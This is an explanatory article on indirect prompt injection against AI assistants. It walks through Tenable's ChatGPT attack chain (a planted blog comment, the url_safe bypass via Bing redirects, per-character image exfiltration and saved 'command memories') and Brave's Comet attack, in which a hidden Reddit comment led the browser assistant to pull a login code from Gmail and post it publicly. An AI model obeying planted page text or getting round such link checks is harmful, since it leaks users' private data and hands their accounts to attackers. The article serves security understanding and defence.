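# Prompt injection through website comments, reviews, compromised plugins and shared links

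## How text on a web page becomes an instruction to an AI assistant

Prompt injection means getting a language model to follow instructions that its developer or user did not intend it to follow. Language models are programs that take in text and produce more text, and they power assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Many assistants now read web pages to look things up or summarise articles for their users, and some can also click buttons or send messages. But web pages carry text from many strangers, and an AI system reading a page will sometimes act on a sentence that a stranger put there for that purpose (a planted instruction).

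The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The candidate can do this without access to the recruiter's system because the recruiter's own software passes the line to the model.

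### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The CV is an example of indirect prompt injection, in which the instruction is in material that the model reads for its user. In direct prompt injection, the person typing into the application supplies the instruction, as when someone gets a shop's customer-service chatbot to write computer code at the shop's expense. The victim of indirect injection is usually the user, who has typed nothing unusual.

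Jailbreaking is an attempt to get past the safety behaviour that a company has trained into its model, for instance to obtain a phishing email. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from prompt injection by the number of parties involved. Jailbreaking involves two parties, the model's provider and a user who wants to get around its safeguards. Prompt injection involves three: the provider, the developer of the application, and an untrusted party, who may be the user or an outside source of text. A planted instruction therefore need not ask for anything a safety filter would recognise. For example, a request to add a link to a website is harmless when it comes from the user but a problem when it comes from a stranger. The categories overlap, since a user who forges a system message to unlock forbidden content is doing both.

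Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave an early description of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They observed that people had until then assumed the attacker was the person typing the prompt. One of their targets was Bing Chat, Microsoft's assistant at the time, which could read the open page from a sidebar in the Edge browser. They put instructions in HTML comments, which are notes in a page's source code that browsers don't display, and the assistant followed them. In one test the instructions gave only a goal, to learn the user's real name. Bing Chat asked about plans for the next day, learned that the user was a journalist, and asked whether they wrote under a pen name. Microsoft's filters blocked some prompts when a user typed them into the chat but not when they came from a page.

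Greshake and colleagues also sorted the attacks by delivery method. A passive injection stays on a page until an assistant retrieves it, while attackers send an active one directly to the victim, for example by email. In a third kind, which they called user-driven, the attacker persuades people to paste the text into an assistant. This kind doesn't fit neatly into either direct or indirect injection, because the user enters text that someone else wrote.

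### What happens when someone asks for a summary

Suppose a reader has an article open, with forty comments under it, and asks an assistant to "summarise this page".

The application sends the request to the model as part of a conversation, which is a list of messages. Each message has a role, a label for where it comes from and how much authority it has. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published description of how its models should behave, lists five roles. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, and user messages from the person using it. Assistant messages are the model's output. Tool messages hold the output of programs the model can call, such as a web search or a function that opens a page.

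To get a web page, the model generates a message addressed to the browsing tool. Ordinary software fetches the page, and the application appends the result to the conversation under the tool role. The application then runs the model again on the whole conversation. This loop continues until the model generates a message that marks the end of its turn. Sidebar assistants can skip the fetch because the browser already has the page.

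A website sends a file of code that contains menus, styling rules, scripts and descriptions meant for search engines, as well as the article and its comments. A developer has to decide how much of this to pass on to the assistant. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) tested four common choices: plain text without markup, the HTML itself, the server's raw response, and a snapshot of the page as a browser renders it. Raw responses were so long that about a quarter of those runs ended in an error, and HTML runs failed almost as often. Plain text almost never failed, which is a good practical reason to strip pages down, but doing so also weakens security.

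The extracted text now joins the model's context, which is all the text the model uses to produce an answer. Here, the context contains the system and developer messages, the reader's request to "summarise this page", the model's call to the browsing tool, and the article with its forty comments. The model then generates a summary. If it has other tools, it may instead generate another tool call, and an instruction in the thirty-first comment could then have significant consequences.

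### Why hidden text survives extraction

A browser applies a page's styling rules before a human visitor sees it, and those rules can hide words that remain in the file. Khodayari and colleagues found text that was the same colour as its background, set in letters a pixel high, positioned far outside the window or placed underneath other elements.

A program that strips the markup from a web page keeps the words but discards the styling, which was the only sign that some of them were hidden from human readers. White text on a white background then looks the same as any other text. Consistent with this, Khodayari and colleagues found that models followed planted text more often when they received plain text (3.9% of trials) than in any other format (1.1% or less). Part of the gap, however, comes from models failing to process overlong pages in the other formats, rather than from resisting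 the planted text.

An extractor that kept only the text visible in a browser would help against white-on-white text, but it would still let through an instruction in an ordinary customer review, which is visible. The page-collecting tools that Kaya and colleagues examined did not separate a site's own text from its visitors' text.

### Why the model has no firm boundary

Before the model runs, software converts the conversation, including the role labels, into tokens, which are each about the size of a word or part of a word. *Agentic Browser Security* (Willison, 2025) describes how trusted instructions and untrusted page text end up in the same stream. The model works by predicting the next token from all the tokens before it.

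Older systems had a similar weakness, and engineers fixed it by separating commands from data. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares language models with telephone networks that carried voices and control signals on one channel, so a caller could operate the switch by whistling. In the 1980s, a standard called Signaling System 7 moved the control signals to a separate channel. Databases were vulnerable to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which stop the database from interpreting a visitor's input as a command.

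Language models have no equivalent separation between instructions and data. David C writes that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'", and he thinks prompt injection may never be fixed as completely as SQL injection. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them.

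A developer also can't simply have the model ignore every instruction it finds on a page. A recipe consists of instructions, and a user may ask the assistant to carry out the setup steps in a manual or find a sports result behind a link marked "click here". Whether the assistant should act on a sentence depends on what the user wanted, so no label on the sentence can determine this in advance.

### Roles and the training that ranks them

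Models have no built-in boundary between instructions and other text, so developers train them to behave as if they had one. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued that models often gave a developer's instructions the same priority as text from strangers. They proposed that system messages should outrank user messages, and user messages should outrank tool output. In their example, a user asks whether the Philadelphia 76ers won last night's basketball game. The first search result contains an instruction to email the user's conversation history to an outside address, and the second contains the score. A model that follows the proposed ranking reports the score and doesn't send the email.

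"The Instruction Hierarchy" describes a way to train a model to ignore instructions planted in web pages. The researchers took existing examples of a model browsing the web and trained a second model to insert instructions into the search results, rewarding it whenever it confused the first. They then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to give the answer it would have given without the planted text. For web pages, they made the blunt assumption that every instruction should be ignored. GPT-3.5 Turbo became more robust, even against kinds of attack left out of the training, but it also refused some harmless requests.

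GPT-3.5 Turbo is long out of date, but the approach is not. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the current order as system, developer, user, tool. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule mathematically. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses. Work down the roles from the most trusted, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of role i. Then:

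Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one response lies in both sets

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise

A lower-ranking instruction therefore counts only when it is compatible with everything above it. Taken literally, this rule would let in some instructions from web pages. If the user asks for a summary and a comment contains an instruction to send an email as well, one response can satisfy both, so the comment would count unless a higher-ranking message forbade it. The *Model Spec* sets a stricter default, under which tool messages and quoted text have "No Authority" unless a higher-ranking instruction delegates some to them. In the notation above, the web page contributes no Cᵢ by default.

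Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini against an attacking model that revised its text after each failure. When human testers then attacked the trained model, adapting as they went, it followed the higher-ranking instructions in 88.2% of cases, up from 63.8% before the training. This is a large gain, but roughly one attempt in eight still succeeded.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers an explanation for such failures. The researchers measured which role a model internally assigns to a piece of text and found that the wording mattered more than the role label. Models treated text that sounded like a user's request as user text even inside a tool message, and attacks succeeded more often when this confusion was stronger. They argue that models resist familiar attacks largely because they have memorised the patterns, which would leave them vulnerable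 to new phrasings. They tested four models of moderate size, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to the largest commercial ones.

This also assumes the application labels the text correctly. Kaya and colleagues found website chatbots that inserted text collected from web pages under the system role, which would give a customer's review the highest authority available.

### Who can write on a page

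A single page can have several authors, and they differ in the access they need and in how well they can hide.

| Author | Access needed | Would human visitors see the text? |
|---|---|---|
| The site's owner | Control of the site | Only if the owner wants them to |
| A business or person posting a listing | An account on the platform | Usually, unless the platform allows formatting that hides text |
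| A commenter or reviewer | An account, or on some sites only a name | Usually, if they scroll far enough |
| The maker of a plugin | The owner's decision to install the plugin | Only if the maker wants them to |
| An intruder | A stolen password or a security flaw | Only if the intruder wants them to |

Website owners have the most places to put instructions: the visible page, its source code, and the headers, which are lines of technical information that a server sends before the page and that browsers do not display. Their aims are often defensive, so a planted instruction is not always an attack on the person using the assistant. Khodayari and colleagues found owners telling AI systems not to reuse personal details, and sign-up forms with instructions designed to expose automated applicants.

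Listings include job advertisements and marketplace offers. Whoever posts one controls a block of text on someone else's site and benefits from some of that site's reputation.

Comments, reviews and forum posts are user-generated content, text that visitors add to a site they do not run. Commenters have the weakest access of anyone in the table, but they are the hardest to keep out because the site invites them to post. Comment systems often restrict formatting, which makes it harder to hide a sentence from readers. That may not matter much, because few people read to the bottom of a long thread, and those who do may take an odd sentence for spam.

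Many people build and run their websites with a content management system such as WordPress, and extend it with plugins made by other companies or by volunteers. A plugin can add text to every page of every site that has installed it. It can also check who is requesting a page and show the text only to machines, which is called cloaking. Khodayari and colleagues warn that their survey would miss a site that showed the text only to particular AI agents.

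An intruder can gain the owner's control over a website without having the owner's reasons to protect visitors. Plugins are one way to get in. Kaya and colleagues list several well-known kinds of security flaw that keep appearing in WordPress plugins.

Sticking to reputable sites therefore protects users less than they might expect. It guards against a hostile owner, but reviewers, plugins and intruders can still add text to a reputable site.

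### From planted text to harm

For a web page to harm someone by this route, four things have to happen. Someone plants the text, an assistant reads it, the model follows it, and the assistant has the access to do harm. The probability of harm from one request is a product, in which the vertical bar means "given that":

P(harm) = P(planted) × P(read | planted) × P(followed | planted, read) × P(harm | planted, read, followed)

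P(planted) is the chance that the page contains such text. It depends on how many people can write on the page and what they stand to gain.

P(read | planted), the probability that the assistant reads the planted text, depends on whether it opens the page and whether the text survives extraction. Attackers can raise this probability by pushing their pages up the search rankings, as Greshake and colleagues pointed out. Some assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which looks up stored text that matches a question and adds it to the model's context. For these assistants, the planted text must also match what the user asks.

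The probability that an AI assistant follows a planted instruction it has read depends on the model's training, the role and format in which the text arrives, and the wording. A test with a fixed list of attacks can underestimate this probability, because a real attacker can keep trying new wordings.

The last factor depends mostly on the assistant's tools. David C advises assuming the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to them. Wallace and colleagues describe an email assistant that can read, send and forward messages. If it obeys an instruction in one incoming email, it could forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Sending a user's private data to an attacker is called exfiltration. An assistant that can only write summaries can leak much less, but it can still mislead users. Greshake and colleagues, for example, got Bing Chat to produce false summaries.

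The chance that a request ends in harm is the product of four probabilities, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose one page in 1,000 carries a planted instruction, the assistant's software passes the text to the model half the time, the model follows it in 2% of those cases, and one time in ten this does real damage. The result is one harmful outcome per million requests, or a thousand per billion. An attacker who knows which page a particular person is about to summarise can plant the text there, which raises the first probability to 1. If the other probabilities stay the same, that person's risk is one in a thousand.

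## A blog comment that ChatGPT read while summarising the page

*HackedGPT*, a November 2025 report by the security company Tenable, describes seven weaknesses in ChatGPT and several ways to combine them. To demonstrate the first weakness, the researchers set up blogs with dummy content and left a comment containing instructions for the AI system that would read the page. When they asked ChatGPT to summarise one of the blogs, it followed the instructions in the comment.

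Greshake and colleagues had shown something similar with Bing Chat in 2023, so this result was not surprising. But in ChatGPT's design, the part that read web pages had no access to the user's private data, and most of the report is about getting round that protection.

### A separate model for reading web pages

ChatGPT's memory stores facts and preferences about the user for use in later conversations. It is on by default, and ChatGPT can save a memory without an explicit request. Tenable found that ChatGPT adds these memories to the system prompt, the instructions from OpenAI that come before every conversation. If the same model also read web pages, its context would contain both the user's memories and whatever a stranger had written in a comment.

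OpenAI seems to have avoided this by using two models. When ChatGPT needs to open a page, it passes the request to a model that identifies itself as SearchGPT, which has fewer capabilities and no access to ChatGPT's memories or the conversation. SearchGPT reads the page and returns an answer, which ChatGPT either shows to the user unchanged or rewrites to fit the question.

The researchers worked this out by experiment. In one test, the user had a stored memory saying that responses should include emojis. SearchGPT's answer did not follow it, which suggests that the browsing model never received the memory.

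Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, an advisory on part of the same research, presumes that OpenAI separated the models to reduce the risk from planted instructions. The separation limits what an attacker gains by fooling the browsing model, but it doesn't make that model harder to fool, which the researchers found very easy to do. A comment could contain an instruction to reveal the user's memories, but SearchGPT has none. In the formula from the previous section, P(followed) stays high and P(harm) falls.

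The weak point was SearchGPT's answer. The user might click a link in it, and ChatGPT would read it as part of the conversation, with the user's memories in its context.

### A phishing link that passed the safety check

The simplest of the four demonstrations needed no private data. The comment led SearchGPT to add a link to a malicious site at the end of its summary. This is phishing, in which an attacker lures people to a fake or harmful page, often to steal a password. Tenable argues that people would be more likely to click the link because they trust ChatGPT. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it on anyone.

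OpenAI had a defence against such links, called url_safe. Before ChatGPT displayed a link or an image, the application sent the address to OpenAI's servers to check whether it was safe. ChatGPT left out any link or image whose address failed the check. OpenAI kept the rules private, but the researchers inferred from their experiments that the result depended on the reputation of the domain (the main part of a web address, such as openai.com), any additions to the address, and the conversation so far.

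The check always approved addresses at bing.com, and Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* explains why this undermined the whole check. Each result on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, links to a bing.com address that forwards the visitor to the actual site. An attacker who got a phishing site indexed by Bing would therefore have a bing.com address that led to it, and the check would approve that address without examining the destination.

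### How an image can carry data out

The url_safe check also had to deal with images. Displaying an image in a ChatGPT answer sends a request to the server that hosts it, without any click from the user. The request contains the image's full address, which can include data. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives the example of an address that ends with private information. Whoever runs the server can read that information in the request log.

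The security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the problem to OpenAI in early 2023, as he recalls in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. Microsoft, whose Bing Chat had the same flaw, blocked such images that May. OpenAI added url_safe in December 2023, but at first left it out of some places, including ChatGPT's apps for Macs and iPhones.

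Images loaded through Bing's forwarding addresses passed the check, but Bing generates each address and nobody else can alter it, so an attacker can't add a user's data to the end. Tenable solved this by getting a separate page indexed for each letter of the alphabet. ChatGPT could then spell out a word such as "Hello" by loading the address for each letter in order.

Researchers had used one address per character before. *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (2024) describes a version in which ChatGPT opened the addresses itself. At the time, it would open only ten per prompt, so each prompt could leak at most ten characters. This is slow, but many things worth stealing, such as names and phone numbers, are short.

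### How the instruction crossed from one model to the other

An attacker now had a way to get data out, but SearchGPT still had no data to send. The instruction had to reach ChatGPT.

Tenable achieved this with a technique it called conversation injection. The comment contained an instruction for SearchGPT to end its summary with a second instruction, meant for ChatGPT. The summary became part of the conversation. When the user sent another message, ChatGPT processed the whole conversation again and followed the second instruction, which was now in what looked like one of its own earlier replies.

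This is awkward to defend against partly because of the roles described in the previous section. The attacker's words arrived second-hand, on the assistant's side of the conversation and not as tool output, so training a model to ignore instructions in tool output wouldn't necessarily cover them.

A user would probably notice a strange instruction at the end of a summary, so the researchers hid it using a bug in how ChatGPT's website displayed code blocks, which left some of the text off the screen. The hidden text was still in the conversation, so ChatGPT could read it, and users could find it by copying the reply.

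In the full attack, a user asks for a summary, gets one that looks normal, and sends a follow-up message. ChatGPT's next reply loads a series of images through Bing, and private information reaches the attacker's server one character at a time. A user who closed the chat after reading the summary would have lost no private information this way, although the phishing link needed no second message.

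Keeping secrets away from the component that reads the page is still a reasonable idea. Rahman and Kim (2026) tested it in *The Framing Gap* on a simulated assistant that held an invented secret and was asked to summarise a page. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, accessed directly and not through ChatGPT. It ignored ten obvious kinds of planted instruction, but some wordings that presented the secret as a routine technical field, such as a checksum, extracted it every time. The leaks stopped when the researchers split the assistant so that the component exposed to the page didn't hold the secret. By their measure, the split assistant kept 90% of its usefulness.

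Each of these trials scored a single decision, so they don't cover an instruction that stays in the conversation and takes effect when the user sends their next message. SearchGPT had no secrets either, but its isolation failed because it could write free text into the context of a model that had them.

### Instructions saved in memory

Conversation injection lasts only as long as the conversation, but the same technique could also make ChatGPT save new memories, which Tenable called "Command Memories". In the demonstration, ChatGPT saved a false memory that the user wanted every response to exfiltrate private information. It then repeated the leak in later chats, including ones unrelated to the blog.

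This attack moves a commenter's text from the bottom of the ranking of roles to the top. The text should have no authority on a web page, but once ChatGPT has saved it as a memory, the application places it alongside OpenAI's own instructions at the start of every conversation. It also looks like something the user asked for, because memory exists partly to hold requests about how ChatGPT should respond.

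Deleting the comment from the blog wouldn't help a user whose ChatGPT memory already contained the instruction, who would have to delete the memory itself. In the demonstration, ChatGPT showed a "Memory updated" notice, which an attentive user might have investigated. The 2024 study of ChatGPT exfiltration had already advised people to review their stored memories from time to time or switch the memory feature off.

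### When a search result is enough

The comment attack works only on people who ask about a page where the attacker has commented. Another variant works even when the user doesn't name a page. Tenable's advisory *OpenAI SearchGPT Results Tampering with Prompt Injection* (March 2025) describes how an attacker can build a website around a topic, get it into Bing's index and wait for someone to ask ChatGPT about that topic.

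The researchers made a jokey site about their own team, which they called the LLM Ninjas. A page containing only planted instructions would have been less likely to get into Bing's index, so they used cloaking. Their server identified OpenAI's software by the headers in its requests and sent it the planted instructions, and all other visitors got a harmless page. When the researchers asked ChatGPT about the LLM Ninjas, it used their site as a source and its answer followed the planted instructions.

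Tenable calls this a "0-click" attack because the victim only has to ask a question. It takes the attacker more work than commenting on a page that people already visit. The attacker has to get a new site into the search results, and ChatGPT may still answer from the short extracts there without opening the site. The test shows that a search result can deliver planted instructions, but it doesn't show how easily an attacker could do the same for a popular question, because nobody else was competing to rank for the LLM Ninjas.

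The comment is also easier to catch because the blog's owner or readers can see and remove it, whereas a person who checks a cloaked site will find nothing wrong. The researchers also found a third way to inject a prompt, using a link that opened ChatGPT and submitted the prompt as soon as someone clicked it.

### What the researchers demonstrated, and on which models

They did most of the work on GPT-4o and repeated some of it on GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Both are now old models.

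| Demonstration | What the user did | What happened | Models shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Asked for a summary of a blog post | The summary ended with a link to a malicious site | GPT-4o and GPT-5 |
| Data theft through a comment | Asked for a summary, then sent another message | ChatGPT leaked private information through image requests | GPT-5 |
| Search | Asked a question | The answer followed text planted on a website | GPT-4o and GPT-5 |
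| Memory | Kept using ChatGPT after one of the attacks | The leak repeated in later conversations | GPT-4o |

The report gives no success rates, so these results show that each attack could work but not how reliably. The researchers also ran the comment tests on their own blogs. On someone else's site, a moderator might reject the comment, or the comment system might shorten it.

Tenable suggests that attackers could scatter such comments across popular blogs and news sites and compromise "countless" users. This is a prediction, and the report describes no attack by anyone other than Tenable and no user who lost data. Tenable says that all of the hundreds of millions of people who use language models could be vulnerable.

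Later accounts of this kind of research can blur the distinction between tests and real attacks. The security company Radware published related ChatGPT attacks under the name ZombieAgent, using emails and shared files instead of web comments. OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), an AI incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, states that data theft "had already occurred" before OpenAI fixed the flaws. But Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes only tests by the company's own researchers.

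How alarming the attack chain is depends partly on which of its flaws a company can repair. Underhill (2025), in *ChatGPT Bugs Put Private Data at Risk*, quotes Süleyman Özarslan, a co-founder of Picus Security, who called the findings "classic web application flaws repackaged for AI". This is a fair description of the Bing exception, since web developers have long known that a trusted site that forwards visitors elsewhere can defeat a check on addresses. The display bug was ordinary too. But repairing these two flaws would not stop a model from following instructions in a comment, a weakness that David C expects to persist.

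### What OpenAI had fixed by November 2025

The researchers reported the url_safe bypass to OpenAI on 10 December 2024 and the memory attack on 30 December. They then asked for updates every few weeks. When they published their advisories on the comment, search and url_safe problems, OpenAI had not deployed a fix for any of them.

Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025), the advisory on links that submit a prompt, records that OpenAI first attempted a fix in April. The researchers found in May that the problem remained. On 11 July, OpenAI told them it had improved its link check and added protections against automatic submission.

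The improved link check can't have closed the Bing route completely, because the demonstrations on GPT-5, which came out a month later, still used it. According to Embrace The Red, url_safe was strengthened again around August 2025. Without dates for the GPT-5 tests, it is unclear whether the Bing route still worked after that change.

OpenAI had fixed only some of the flaws by the time the full report appeared in November. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Hack ChatGPT Memories and Web Search Features* likewise noted that some of the attacks still worked on GPT-5. Neither account gives a complete list of which of the seven findings OpenAI had fixed.

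### What has changed since

In January 2026, OpenAI published a new rule for web addresses. The old check depended heavily on whether a domain was trustworthy. OpenAI acknowledged that this fails when a trusted site forwards visitors elsewhere. That was the flaw in the Bing exception, though the post doesn't mention Bing. Under the new rule, ChatGPT loads an address automatically only if a separate web crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already found that exact address in public. The crawler won't have found an address that somebody has just made up to carry a user's email address, so ChatGPT either tries another site or warns the user before opening the link.

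An attacker can still use one public page per character if the crawler has found them all. Embrace The Red points out that a large blog probably has enough indexed pages already, and that an attacker with thousands could send more data per request. Each request can convey up to log₂ N bits if the attacker has N pages. With 36 pages, one for each letter and digit, that is about 5.2 bits, and a sixteen-digit card number takes sixteen requests. With 1,000 pages, one for each three-digit group, it takes six. Rehberger suggests stopping ChatGPT from visiting the same address more than once in a session, which would make repeated characters harder to send.

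Radware had used the one-address-per-character method in its own attacks, which it reported to OpenAI in September 2025. By then ChatGPT would not add data to an address, but it would still open a prepared list of addresses exactly as written. OpenAI had also blocked ChatGPT from opening an attacker's addresses from memory, and from using memory in the same chat as connectors, which link ChatGPT to services such as Gmail. The researchers found that the restriction on connectors only stopped ChatGPT from using memory after a connector, so it could still read its memory first and then use a connector. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December 2025.

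These measures protect private data, but they don't stop planted text from changing a summary. In May 2026 *ChatGPhish*, by the security company Permiso, showed that the phishing part of the attack was still possible. Researchers planted instructions on a page of the code-sharing site GitHub and on a page of their own, then summarised each with ChatGPT from Firefox. ChatGPT gave a genuine summary followed by a fake account warning with a working link. In other versions of the attack, it displayed an image from the attacker's server, such as a QR code leading to another site. Loading the image also revealed the reader's IP address and the time of the request, but the tests did not extract any chats or memories.

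OpenAI first told Permiso it could not reproduce the problem. It classed a revised report as not applicable, and later as a duplicate of an issue someone else had reported. The researchers put their text in the body of the pages rather than in a comment, so a site that restricts formatting in comments might have blocked this version.

People who want stronger protection can turn on Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced for organisations in February and extended to personal accounts in June. It limits browsing to stored copies of web pages and removes images from responses, which would have blocked the image requests in the comment attack. Willison (2026) argued that this mode's existence implies that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers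 Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026), researchers found a way round Lockdown Mode through another ChatGPT feature, and OpenAI fixed the flaw in September.

For everyone else, much depends on how often ChatGPT follows planted instructions. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) gives no failure rate, but it states that most of the attacks the company knows of fail because its safety training leads the model to refuse. OpenAI tries to limit the damage from the rest, for example by asking users to confirm before ChatGPT sends information from their conversation to a third party.

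Besides testing their simulated assistant, Rahman and Kim ran a small outside check on the ChatGPT product itself, using their own account and an invented secret. ChatGPT leaked nothing in 48 valid trials, although GPT-4o outside the product had leaked every time under the most effective wordings. They couldn't tell whether the model, the link check or something else prevented the leaks. By the statistical method they use elsewhere in the study, 48 trials without a leak are still compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 7%.

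## A Reddit comment that took over the Comet browser's assistant

An agentic browser is a web browser whose built-in assistant can open pages, click and type using the user's logged-in accounts. OpenAI kept the model that read web pages for ChatGPT away from the user's private data, but agentic browsers usually lack this separation, so the assistant that reads a stranger's comment can also open the user's email.

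Perplexity, best known for its AI search engine, makes an agentic browser called Comet. In an August 2025 post, Artem Chaikin and Shivan Kaul Sahib of Brave, which makes a competing browser, showed that one Reddit comment could get Comet's assistant to give away access to the user's Perplexity account. Willison's *Agentic Browser Security* comments on their post and has the same title.

### From a summary to a stolen login code

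The researchers left a comment under a Reddit post with instructions hidden behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until a reader clicks on it. People scrolling past would see a blank bar, but the words were still in the page. A user then opened the post and clicked Comet's "Summarize the current webpage" button, and everything after that happened without the user's involvement.

| Step | What the assistant did | Permission it used |
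|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the Reddit page, including the text behind the spoiler tag | Reading the open page |
| 2 | Opened the user's Perplexity account page and found their email address | Opening other pages, with the user's Perplexity login |
| 3 | Entered that address on a Perplexity login page, so that Perplexity emailed a one-time code | Typing and submitting forms |
| 4 | Opened Gmail and read the code | The user's Gmail login |
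| 5 | Replied to the attacker's comment with the email address and the code | Posting from the user's Reddit account |

Summarizing a page requires only the first of these permissions, but Comet's assistant had all of them. Comet also passed part of the page to its model without distinguishing it from the user's request.

In the third step, the assistant had to request a new code even though the user was already logged in at perplexity.ai. The comment gave the address with an extra full stop at the end. That address leads to the same site, but browsers treat it as a different domain, so the existing login didn't apply.

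A one-time code is supposed to prove that the person logging in can read the account holder's email, which stops a stranger who knows only the address. It did not stop this attack because the assistant could read the inbox too.

With the address and the code, the attacker could log in to the victim's Perplexity account. Such codes usually expire within minutes, so a real attacker would have to watch the thread or write a program to do it. Chaikin and Sahib warn that attackers could use the same method to reach bank accounts, company systems and cloud storage. They didn't demonstrate this, but an assistant that can fetch one login code from an inbox could presumably fetch others.

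### Why the data went out through the comment box

Tenable's researchers had to get data out of ChatGPT one image request at a time. With Comet it took a single Reddit reply.

A comment box accepts whatever a logged-in user types, including an email address and a short code, so the attacker doesn't need a server to receive them. The assistant sends the data to Reddit, the site the user chose to read, so a check on the reputation of web addresses, like OpenAI's url_safe, would have found nothing wrong.

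The public reply is a drawback for the attacker, because the victim might notice it and anyone else who reads the thread can use the code first. Even if the attacker never gets to use the code, the victim's email address has been posted on Reddit.

Sites with comments therefore make it easier for an attacker to plant an instruction, because strangers can post there, and to do harm once the model follows it, because the assistant can post there too.

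### What the same-origin policy does

People often have their bank's website open in one tab and an unfamiliar site in another. The same-origin policy, a rule browsers have enforced for decades, prevents the unfamiliar site from reading the bank balance. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, call the policy essential to modern browser security.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, give the exact definition. The origin of a page w has three parts:

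o(w) = (scheme, host, port)

The scheme is the "http" or "https" at the start of the address, the host is the name of the site, and the port is a number that is usually left out. A script, which is a program that runs inside a web page, may read another page's data only if the two pages have the same origin. Two pages at www.example.com normally do, but their origins differ if one uses http and the other https, or if one address lacks the "www". Browsers are similarly strict about logins, which is why the extra full stop worked in Brave's demonstration.

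The policy restricts scripts, but it doesn't stop a user from copying a figure from a bank statement and pasting it into a forum. An assistant that controls the browser can do the same. In the Comet attack, the browser was logged in to both Gmail and Reddit, so Gmail displayed the page and Reddit accepted the reply. No script on Reddit tried to read anything from Gmail. The one-time code moved from one site to the other through the model's context, which the policy doesn't cover.

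Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven agentic browsers in January and February 2026 to see how much of this separation they kept. The tests used frames, which display content from another site, such as an advertisement, within a page. The assistants in Comet, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and the agent mode of OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas could all read frames from other origins. The researchers argue that the barrier between sites on these browsers is only as strong as the model's resistance to prompt injection.

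They completed an attack only on Atlas, where a page could steal from a frame inside it and a frame could steal from the page around it. They asked each assistant to follow the page's instructions and didn't try to write a subtle injection. Atlas complied, while Comet, Claude and Gemini refused. OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include a full prompt injection. That describes the test fairly, but declining the report did not change the architecture that made the attack possible.

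Firefox had the most cautious design of the seven. When the user clicked a button to summarise a page, its assistant received the page's text without any frames. The assistant could not click or type on websites, and it was much less useful for anything except summaries.

Wang and colleagues tried to restore the policy with a system called SOPGuard. It labels each piece of data with its origin and asks the user before the assistant writes that data on a site with a different origin. In the Comet attack, SOPGuard would have asked the user before the assistant posted the reply on Reddit. It stopped every violation in the researchers' own benchmark and slowed the browser by about 2% to 6%.

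Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, argue that restoring the policy is neither sufficient nor necessary. A Reddit comment could lead an assistant to post the user's private Reddit messages in a public thread without the data ever leaving its origin. A user may also want an assistant to collect laptop specifications from several shops and put them in a notes app, which is harmless but crosses origins repeatedly. The argument seems logically right to me, but the first objection doesn't apply to the Comet attack, in which the user's data did cross from one site to another.

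### The two accounts of the fix

Perplexity knew about this kind of attack before Brave reported it. In April 2025, before Comet's launch, it hired the security company Trail of Bits to test the browser. The company's *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes several attacks in which a user asked for a summary of a page and the assistant sent the user's Gmail messages to an attacker. In one, the page presented its article as a set of fragments to collect, and the first fragment's address redirected to Gmail.

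Another attack used a fake system warning that succeeded only because it contained accidental spelling mistakes. When the testers corrected them, the assistant identified the warning as fraudulent. This suggests that it is hard to predict which wording will succeed. Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, said the audit had helped the company close these gaps before launch.

Brave found the attack on 25 July 2025 and reported it to Perplexity the same day. Perplexity acknowledged the report and put in a first fix on 27 July, but Brave retested a day later and found the fix incomplete. On 11 August Brave gave a week's notice that it would publish. Its final test on 13 August suggested that the fix now worked, and it published the post on 20 August. After more testing, Brave added an update saying that Perplexity still hadn't fully mitigated this kind of attack and that it had reported the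 problem again.

Perplexity said that it had patched the flaw and that no user data had been compromised. Nothing Brave published conflicts with the claim about user data, since Brave demonstrated an attack and did not report any victims. Whether the flaw was patched depends on what counts as the flaw, because Perplexity could have blocked the attack in the video and still left the assistant open to a differently worded comment. That is roughly what Brave's update describes.

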